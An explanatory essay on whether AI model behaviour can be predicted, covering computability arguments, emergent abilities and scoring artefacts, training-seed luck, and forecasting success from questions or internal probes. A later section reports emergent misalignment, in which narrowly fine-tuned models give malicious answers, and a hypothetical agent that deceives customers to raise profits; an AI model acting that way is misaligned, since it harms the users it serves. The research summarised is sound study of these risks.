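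A universal computer is hard to predict on some inputs, but Gödel's and Turing's theorems don't imply that those inputs are common or that anyone will ever use one. For example, a laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, and its calculator's answer to 2 + 2 is still predictable. Some writers draw much broader conclusions. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* argues from these theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) says the halting problem shows that computers can't predict the outcomes of their algorithms before executing them.

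### The finite table

In practice, prompts and replies both have a maximum length. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and its prompts are 1,000 tokens long. The number of possible prompts is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

With greedy decoding, fixed arithmetic and a limit on the length of the reply, each prompt has exactly one reply. The model is then equivalent to a table with 10^4,699 rows. Any property of its replies that a program can check is decidable, because the program can check every row. For example, it could determine whether any reply describes 221 as prime.

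No physical computer could finish this task. Suppose each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that tested 10^20 prompts a second. After 10^18 seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, they would have tested 10^118 prompts, or one in every 10^4,581. Current models accept far longer prompts, so their tables are much larger. This obstacle is a matter of size, specifically the number of possible inputs, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters. To avoid it, someone would need a proof that covers huge numbers of rows at once, as the compact proofs for small networks are meant to do.

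In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reply that finiteness doesn't help much, because verifying any computer would take a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to verify it. This exaggerates the memory needed. If a computer has 1,000 bits of memory and no outside input, a second computer with only about twice the memory could simulate it and count its steps. If the first is still running after 2^1000 steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. But counting that far is impossible, so Melo and colleagues are right that the task is hopeless in practice.

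Turing's argument also has a version for programs with a time limit. Suppose a checker could always find out in 500 steps whether a program stops within 1,000 steps. A program like D could run the checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. So no checker can be right about every program while taking much less time than the programs themselves. For bounded questions, the argument supports only a claim like Wolfram's about irreducibility, and a predictor with enough computing power could still answer them.

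### Models that always stop

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems so that they always stop. A single forward pass always stops, and so does a reply with a length limit. But an agent that keeps calling the model until a task is done may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

This makes the agent's properties decidable but not necessarily feasible to check. Melo and colleagues therefore want to limit the computation to about 2^80 steps, rather than a number like 2^1,000,000. A data centre that carried out 10^18 steps a second would take about two weeks to complete 2^80 steps, but could never complete 2^1,000,000.

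They also describe a way to guarantee a property without predicting the model's output. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one that is guaranteed to pass. For example, if an image classifier should report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, the software can change anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. The final number will then be in range whatever the network produces.

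The guarantee depends on how accurate the judge is. A program can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but nobody has one that reliably recognises harmful advice. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that the replacement outputs may make the system less accurate. The method also works only if the model always stops, because the judge can check only finished outputs.

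### When the forecast is part of the prompt

Some forecasts fail even for a single short reply. Suppose a prompt states a forecast of the model's answer, either "yes" or "no", and instructs the model to give the other answer. If the forecast is "yes", an obedient model answers "no", and if it is "no", the model answers "yes". No forecast in the prompt can be right, however much computing power the forecaster has. If M(f) is the model's reply to a prompt that contains the forecast f, a correct forecast has to satisfy

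f = M(f)

This equation has no solution because M swaps the two answers. The model's size is irrelevant, since a one-line program can also swap "yes" and "no".

Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed. Takács traces it to Karl Popper's 1950 articles, in which he used Gödel's work to argue that self-prediction is impossible. From 1960, Donald MacKay developed a related argument, that people can't accept a prediction of their own choice as settled before they choose. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considered someone whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. He pointed out that it would be simple to program a computer to do the same.

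The forecaster can avoid the problem by running a copy of the model on the actual prompt and keeping the result private, so that the model can't react to it. Even a forecaster who has to write "yes" in the prompt can privately know that the reply will be "no". Correcting the written forecast to "no" wouldn't work, because that would change the prompt and therefore the reply. The argument rules out only a correct forecast that the model reads before it answers.

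Scriven anticipated this reply and argued that keeping the forecast secret isn't enough if the subject can work it out without being told. A subject with the same information as the predictor and enough computing power can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite. In that case, he concluded, the predictor can't use that information to make a correct prediction, even a secret one.

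David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in this argument in their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They point out that the predictor and the subject must both finish their calculations, and that each calculation depends on the other. Suppose the subject can do at most a million steps before it must choose, and the predictor can do ten million. The predictor can simulate all of the subject's steps and learn its choice. The subject runs out of steps while trying to simulate the predictor, and has to choose without knowing the forecast. If the limits are reversed, the subject can work out the forecast and choose otherwise.

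For any predictor, then, some possible subject can escape it, but if a subject's calculations are limited, some predictor can succeed against it. Lewis and Richardson also considered a subject that can postpone its choice until it has finished calculating, however long that takes. If the predictor can do the same, both might calculate forever, and the subject would never make a choice to predict.

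To escape prediction in this way, a language model would have to work out what a full copy of itself would output, and do so before reaching its own token limit. The copy does at least as much computation as the model, so the model can't finish simulating it and still respond within that limit. Someone who runs a copy and keeps the forecast private can therefore predict the model's output.

A forecast of how often a subject will choose an option can sometimes remain correct after it is published. Scriven claimed that the subject can defeat such forecasts just as easily, for instance by choosing the option (100 − r)% of the time when the forecast is r%, so 30% of the time when the forecast is 70%. But if the forecast is 50%, this rule makes it correct. To defeat every forecast, the subject needs a rule with a sudden jump, such as always choosing the option when the forecast is below 50% and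 never choosing it otherwise.

Philosophers still disagree about what the problem implies for determinism. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael imagines a being that knows the position and motion of every particle and has to reveal its prediction to a device built to make that prediction false. Takács concludes that determinism contradicts itself, while *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the problem has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. The yes-or-no prompt supports the second view, because every step of the model's computation is fixed and an onlooker who says nothing can predict both the failed forecast and the reply.

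### Predicting a more capable system

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy bases a limit on ability instead of on logic. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that people can't precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of such a system.
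2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the system.
4. But the system is smarter than any person by definition, so the supposition is false.

The third step is weak because someone can reproduce a decision without being smart enough to find it. Someone with a copy of a deterministic chess program can predict all its moves by entering the same positions, and can use those moves to beat far stronger players without getting any better at chess. If "person" means someone without a computer, the proof may describe a real limit, but only for that predictor. If the person may use a copy of the system, the person and the copy together are as capable as the system, so there is no contradiction.

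Even without a copy, a less capable predictor can get many individual decisions right. In speculative decoding, a small model correctly predicts a good share of a larger model's tokens. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions can be better than chance, and his proof rules out only a predictor that gets every decision right. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This is doubtful for questions with a single correct answer. If asked whether 221 is prime, a weak model might answer either way, but a very capable one will almost certainly say no, and anyone who can multiply 13 by 17 can predict that.

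Chess also shows that someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. As Yampolskiy notes, the developers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which move it would make on each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it did. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Similarly, if a system can find the factors of a huge number, we can predict that they will multiply to give that number without knowing what they are.

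To make this kind of prediction, we need to know what the system is trying to do and how well it can do it. In chess, the goal is explicit and the rules limit the means. An agent told to increase a company's profits could succeed by improving the product or by deceiving customers, and we could forecast the profits correctly without knowing which it would do. Yampolskiy similarly writes that most possible paths to a desirable result are themselves undesirable. A system might also use facts that nobody else knows, so people might not recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance.

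His paper also gives examples of what people might still predict about a superintelligent system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected its makers' values to shape what it eventually does with the world, and the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics rule out some outcomes. Both predictions are about broad results and would be of almost no use in predicting the system's next sentence.

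Yampolskiy's limit therefore depends on who is making the prediction, though it may be permanent for people without a copy of the system. An overseer with a copy could run it to learn what the model will write, but might still not understand a plan it writes well enough to judge whether the plan is safe. And if running an agent is the only way to learn what it will do, the overseer needs somewhere to run it where its actions can't cause harm.

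Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from his proof, because some guarantees don't depend on predicting individual actions. For example, a chess program can be far stronger than its programmers and surprise them on every turn, but they can be certain it will never make an illegal move if the software discards illegal moves before choosing.

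## Whether behaviour that emerges with scale can be foreseen

People often call a surprising ability in a language model emergent, and some conclude that nobody could have predicted it. Whether they are right depends on whether the model has already been trained. Anyone with a trained model's weights and enough computing power can find out what it will do by running it. A larger model that hasn't been trained yet has no weights to run, so any forecast has to come from smaller models.

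The physicist Philip Anderson popularised the idea of emergence with his 1972 essay "More Is Different". In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo summarise him as arguing that new properties may appear as a system becomes more complex, and that even a precise understanding of its microscopic details may not be enough to predict them. This could mean that deriving those properties takes too much work, which philosophers call weak emergence, or that no derivation exists, which they call strong emergence.

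### Behaviour that someone has to simulate

In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system. His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive.

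In the Game of Life, a row of three live cells turns into a column of three and back again forever, so it's easy to predict its state after a million steps. The R pentomino starts with only five live cells, but it scatters debris across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. Bedau reports that it settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

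Bedau's definition applies easily to language models. The rules are the forward pass and the method of choosing tokens, and the outside conditions are the prompt and any web pages or tool results that arrive later. Bedau also counts chance events as outside conditions, so the definition covers random sampling. The presence of the statement "221 is not prime" in a reply is a large-scale state, and it is weakly emergent if it can be derived only by running the model.

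Bedau says that anyone who knows the rules and all the outside conditions can in principle predict a weakly emergent state with complete certainty by simulating the system. He adds that even an imaginary being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate it, though she would get the answer sooner. Weak emergence therefore doesn't support the claim that emergent behaviour can't be predicted regardless of computing power.

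It's also unclear how much of a language model's behaviour is weakly emergent in this strict sense. The definition requires that the behaviour can be derived only by simulation, which is close to computational irreducibility, and nobody has proved this of a language model. The modular addition network doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone can work out its answers with a single addition.

Some philosophers object that a definition of emergence based on what can be derived describes our knowledge rather than the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* offers an interpretation meant to answer this objection. Whether it succeeds matters little for prediction, because a simulation gives the right answer either way.

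The philosopher David Chalmers uses the same term more loosely. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), he calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. Whether something is unexpected depends on the observer. In an older note attached to the text, he describes emergence as a psychological property. By this standard, a model's ability to add three-digit numbers could be emergent for someone who has never seen a language model, but not for someone who uses one every day.

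### What would count as evidence of strong emergence

Strong emergence would be an obstacle even for a predictor with unlimited computing power. Chalmers defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about its parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. One of his reasons is that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. He doesn't classify neural networks or the Game of Life as strongly emergent, because their high-level properties follow from their low-level ones, though the deduction may be very difficult.

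Bedau is more sceptical of strong emergence. In the version he discusses, the whole influences its parts directly, in a way the parts' own activity doesn't explain. He considers this logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and notes that its defenders kept citing the same scientific work from about 25 years earlier.

Strong emergence in a language model would mean that the arithmetic sometimes came out differently from what the specification implies. Suppose a chip multiplied two numbers correctly in every test but got a different product whenever the model was writing about grief. If engineers ruled out faults in the chip and the software, and saw the same effect on other chips, that would be evidence that the subject of the text was affecting the multiplication. A reply that surprises everyone is not evidence of strong emergence, because the ordinary arithmetic may well produce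 it.

Researchers who compare outputs across machines might notice such an effect, but the differences they have traced so far came from ordinary causes such as rounding and the order of addition.

Even a conscious language model could have predictable output. Chalmers points out that a system could have new qualities without new behaviour. If a model had experiences that nobody could deduce from its weights, but those experiences didn't affect the arithmetic, a copy would still write the same text.

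Someone could also defend the claim by counting only deductions small enough to carry out in the physical universe. A model's behaviour over all 10^4,699 prompts in the earlier example would then be strongly emergent, unless someone found a proof that covered many prompts at once. But this makes strong emergence depend on the number of prompts, which is the kind of obstacle the size view describes.

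### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Training is also a program, so in principle someone could find out what a future model will do by running its training with the same data, code, seed and arithmetic. But that amounts to building the model, and developers want a forecast before they spend the money. When machine-learning researchers talk about emergence, they usually mean that such forecasts fail.

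Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed close to random guessing across a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
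| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Solving maths word problems with a chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion |

A model's failure at a task can be misleading about whether larger models will succeed. On the Word in Context benchmark, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had proposed.

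These sizes are now only of historical interest. Wei and colleagues pointed out that the threshold for an ability isn't fixed and could fall with better training data. Two years later, other researchers studied the rise above chance on MMLU in open models with at most 13 billion parameters.

### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues think that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They start from the observation that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. For illustration, they assume a power law:

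loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is positive and α is negative. A model's chance of getting one token right is then roughly p = e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. But an arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right. If the answer has T tokens and errors are independent, the chance of full marks is p^T, the formula introduced earlier for predicting a whole answer. For an answer of ten tokens:

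| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |

Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount from each row to the next. Counting wrong tokens would therefore show steady progress, while marking whole answers would show almost no improvement at first and then a rise of 24 percentage points in the last step.

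A short test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The choice of models can exaggerate the effect too. The GPT-3 family available to Schaeffer and colleagues had four sizes. The largest, at 175 billion parameters, was 26 times as big as the next, so any rise in score between those two looks like a single leap.

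Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which is that a small change in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the correct one rises from 45% to 55%, the model's mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the square of the probability the model gave to the wrong option, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20.

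Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, relied on either exact matching or multiple-choice marking. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

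### What the change of metric leaves unexplained

If the explanation is right, researchers can foresee a jump in arithmetic scores by calculating p^T, but they first have to forecast p for the particular task. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the usual scores were still near random. They wrote that this improvement did not explain the jump in the scores or let them predict the model size at which it would happen.

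People also often care about the score that changes abruptly. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in a ten-digit account number goes to the wrong account, so a forecast that the average number of wrong digits will fall from two to one is of limited use to the bank.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the Brier score, a smooth metric, can improve without the model getting better at the task. Suppose every question has four options and the correct ones are evenly spread. A model that always puts 100% on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, where lower is better. The score halves although neither model uses the question. Such an improvement could make a curve look smooth before the model has learned anything about the task.

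Some jumps also remain under continuous metrics. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still saw jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they measured the probability of the correct answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes researchers who believe that such abilities appear when a model's pretraining loss, a measure of its error on general text, falls below a tipping point. If so, a forecaster who knew the tipping point could predict which future model would cross it, because pretraining loss is relatively easy to forecast. But the tipping point is hard to find before any model has reached it.

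A jump in ability can be real and still be foreseeable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong argument against calling emergence a mirage. The task is a good counterexample to the idea that the choice of metric causes every jump. But someone who knows how many layers the task needs can predict which models will fail.

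### Forecasting an ability before it appears

When every existing model scores at chance on a task, their scores show no trend from which to predict a later model's score. Snell and colleagues obtained a trend by fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rise above chance at an earlier stage than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning examples make this happen earlier.

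They describe performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a threshold E, and then rising in a straight line:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score for guessing and A is the slope. For instance, if B is 25%, E is 2.0 and A is 50 percentage points per unit of loss, a model with a loss of 2.1 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.8 scores 35%. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

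E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted k, α and C to the results. They then reduced D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, so that the formula gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. This is fairly precise, because a fall of 0.1 in the loss means a model typically gives the correct token about 11% more probability, such as 22% instead of 20%. In the best cases, the method predicted success for models trained with four times as much computing power as those used to make the forecast.

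A factor of four is useful but small. According to figures collected by Wei and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 used more than 13 times the training computation of the 13-billion-parameter version, so a forecaster who applied this method with only the smaller model might not have predicted the ability to do four-digit addition. Stronger models had also already succeeded on all four benchmarks, so the results don't show how often the method would predict a jump that doesn't happen.

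The method also works only for tasks that someone has thought of and can supply examples for. Wei and colleagues noted that developers probably don't know everything a model can do when prompted. Forecasting whether a model will pass a given test is much easier than listing every ability it will have.

Nevertheless, the results count against the "inherent unpredictability" that the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to emergent behaviour. If extra training on a weaker model can reveal roughly when an ability will appear, the ability was at least partly predictable, and researchers had been looking at the wrong measurements.

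### How reliable the trend lines are

Forecasts can fail even for tasks on which small models already do better than chance. Researchers often assume that a task's score, y, depends on a model's perplexity, x, by a formula such as

y = a · e^(cx) + b

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved along a smooth curve as the models' loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

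Small differences in set-up could change the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices and also differed in other details. Changing the text used to measure perplexity could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and one family of curves, so it isn't an estimate of how much of a model's behaviour is predictable. Some of the failures have a simple explanation. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models were too similar in perplexity, but a study with a wider range found one. Lourie and colleagues say that their result concerns current practice and that better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

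*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast a language model's accuracy on a task, instead of a formula chosen in advance. The network uses the model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens, rather than one average loss. Over 66 tasks, its forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models that it had not seen in training. However, a method with a low average error can still miss a few sudden jumps, and a model's past scores on a task are little help in forecasting while they are all at chance.

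*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same pretraining loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and architecture, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. This regularity could make forecasts more dependable, but developers usually change the data from one generation to the next. The paper also concludes that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularities in task scores but not eliminate them.

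### Luck in training

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data with the same settings, can have different abilities because of the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned a method that works for longer numbers and one of models that mostly failed.

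Differences between models of the same size can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose 40% of the models of one size score 90% and the rest score zero, and at the next size 60% score 90%. The average rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score goes from zero to 90%. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could therefore report a sudden new ability.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the clusters came from strict marking. They replaced accuracy with the model's highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, and the clusters remained. Successful models appeared only with at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer, so there was a real minimum size. But success became the most common result only in larger models, so anyone who trained just one model of each size would have overestimated that minimum.

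Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much. For a more realistic test, the researchers instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, some scored near zero while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently reached that level with 10%. Resetting two layers isn't the same as training from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how much luck affects the largest models.

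Developers can save the seed and repeat the run, but nobody knows how to predict from the seed which cluster the model will end up in.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found part of the mechanism in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. An ability appeared abruptly, at a random time during training, when the model learned the attention patterns the task depends on. Developers who know which pattern to look for could therefore monitor it during training, but they might get little warning because the ability arrives with the pattern.

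### A surprise from narrow training

Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes, and the models began giving harmful or malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, although it emerges from narrow training and not from an increase in size.

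Emergent misalignment was discovered by experiment, and later researchers have tried to work out whether anyone could have predicted it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that researchers can largely predict before fine-tuning which prompts will get bad answers. They ran the fine-tuning examples through the original model, averaged its internal activations, and measured how far the activations for a new prompt were from that average. This distance strongly predicted how malicious the fine-tuned model's answer would be. The paper also reports that training examples written as requests for advice, which resemble the test questions, caused much more misalignment than examples with the same meaning written as code to complete.

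*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards. The training changed the model's activations for test questions in much the same directions as its activations for the training examples. Both results suggest that the model is generalising in a fairly ordinary way, by treating new questions like the training examples they resemble.

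How well a model behaves before the narrow training doesn't predict whether that training will make it misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took four models whose earlier training had given them different rates of misalignment, and fine-tuned each on three datasets known to cause misalignment. All four models, including those with the lowest initial rates, became misaligned on all three datasets.

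The size of the effect can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but the lengths of the responses in the data largely explained this. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The researchers also found no internal signal that consistently showed when misalignment was about to begin.

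This last result is compatible with the success in predicting bad answers from activations. The distance measure predicts which prompts will get the worst answers once a model has become misaligned, and researchers can now do this reasonably well for datasets like those they have studied. The unsuccessful signals were supposed to show when during training the model would become misaligned.

They also developed these methods after Betley and colleagues had shown there was an effect to predict. Someone with the original model and the insecure code could have fine-tuned a copy and questioned it at any time. The effect went unnoticed because people had no reason to ask a model trained on code about anything else, not because of secrecy or a lack of computing power. The distance measure could help find the next such effect because it ranks prompts before any fine-tuning, but someone still has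 to write the prompts and decide what counts as a bad answer.

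## Predicting probabilities instead of exact outputs

A forecast can be useful without being certain. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how often the model's diagnoses will be wrong, and a developer wants to know how likely it is that at least one of a million users will get instructions for making a poison. Researchers can now estimate some of these probabilities, in some cases before the model generates any text.

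### The limit set by random sampling

Suppose a forward pass gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program draws one of them at random. A forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly does best by always guessing the first token, which is right 60% of the time. Guessing each token as often as the model would draw it is worse, because the guess then matches the draw only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. Neither an explanation of the model nor more computing power can raise the 60%. To do better, the forecaster would need to know the random seed, which determines the draw.

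These chances multiply over a long answer, so an exact match soon becomes very unlikely, but the content may still be easy to predict. If nearly all the answers the model might write about 221 include the statement that it isn't prime, we can be almost certain that the model will write this, even if we can't predict the exact wording.

This limit does not depend on the number of parameters. It applies to microgpt as much as to a model with a trillion parameters, and greedy decoding removes it in both.

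### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being correct should be correct. A good forecast must be calibrated, but calibration alone is not enough. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right overall, with 90% right on the easier half and 50% on the harder half. One forecaster predicts 70% for every question, and another predicts 90% for the easier questions and 50% for the harder ones. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide which answers to check.

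| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 70% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Says 90% or 50% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The Brier score is again an average squared error, here between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if wrong). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a forecaster that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones and 1 for one that always ranks correct answers higher. If random sampling gives the model's answer to each harder question an even chance of being correct, nobody without the seed can beat the second forecaster, so an AUROC below 1 doesn't always mean the forecaster has missed something.

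### Forecasting success from the question

The simplest forecasters use only the question's text. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained 492 of them, one for each combination of 41 language models, four ways of turning text into numbers, and three standard statistical methods. Each forecaster was trained on one model's results on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and then predicted which of the remaining questions that model would get right. Most did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7.

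Even a mediocre forecaster could help an operator turn away questions the model would probably get wrong. This worked fairly well when the operator accepted errors on 20% of the remaining questions, but mostly because the best model was already right 75% of the time. An operator who tolerated errors on only 10% or less could keep a much smaller share of the questions. The forecasts were also worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks the forecasters had not trained on.

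Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales to describe what a question demands, covering things like logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning gets about half of the level 2 questions on that scale right, so it will probably fail a level 4 question however much it knows.

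They trained a separate forecaster for each of 15 language models. The average AUROC was 0.84, and the forecasts differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to forecast from the question's text. It had the same AUROC, but its forecasts were off by four points, and training it took 300 hours on a GPU instead of four seconds on a laptop chip.

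Much of the improvement over *PredictaBoard* probably comes from the questions. On the same mixture of tasks, even a simple forecaster based on the words in the question had an AUROC of 0.81. A mixture of easy and hard tasks is easier to forecast, since recognising the task already tells you roughly how likely the model is to succeed. The results for unfamiliar benchmarks support this explanation:

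| Forecaster | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Demands of the question | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Language model reading the question | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Words in the question | 0.81 | 0.48 |

When Zhou and colleagues removed a whole benchmark from the forecasters' training data, the word-based forecaster did no better than guessing on that benchmark. The demand-based forecaster got worse but still worked, which suggests that its scales describe something that carries over between tests. Zhou and colleagues expect that more varied training questions would prevent most of this decline.

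### Reading the outcome from internal states

Someone with access to a model's activations can look there for signs of success or failure. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results.

In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues read the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after they processed the question but before they generated the first token of the answer. A linear probe trained on trivia questions predicted whether the answer would be correct, and it also worked on other sets of factual questions. It did better than forecasters without access to the model's internals and the models' stated confidence.

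Prediction gets harder if the model reasons for a long time before it answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested whether a model's activations before generation could predict if the most common of its five answers would be correct. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b set to high reasoning effort, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, had an AUROC of only 0.64. A small neural network had 0.76, so the activations held some information that a weighted sum couldn't capture. But in predicting the exact success rate, the neural network lost more accuracy at high effort than the linear probe did.

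Probes for other kinds of behaviour can also fail on new data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes ten probes used to predict whether a model would later write a particular marker. The best had a median score of 0.66 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. Another scored 0.93 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.49, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have made it look excellent.

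A probe that predicts a model's output well may be detecting something other than the model's choice. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict which multiple-choice option a model would pick, using the model's internal state before the answer appeared. In 155 cases where the model answered incorrectly, the probe's prediction matched the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17.4% of the time. The probe had mostly learned to detect the correct option, so it predicted the model's choice well only when the model answered correctly.

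The same researchers looked at 214 pairs of runs in which the model answered the same question differently. The probe matched each run's own answer 54% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. Random draws later in the text may have determined which answer each run gave, in which case no probe could have done better at that point.

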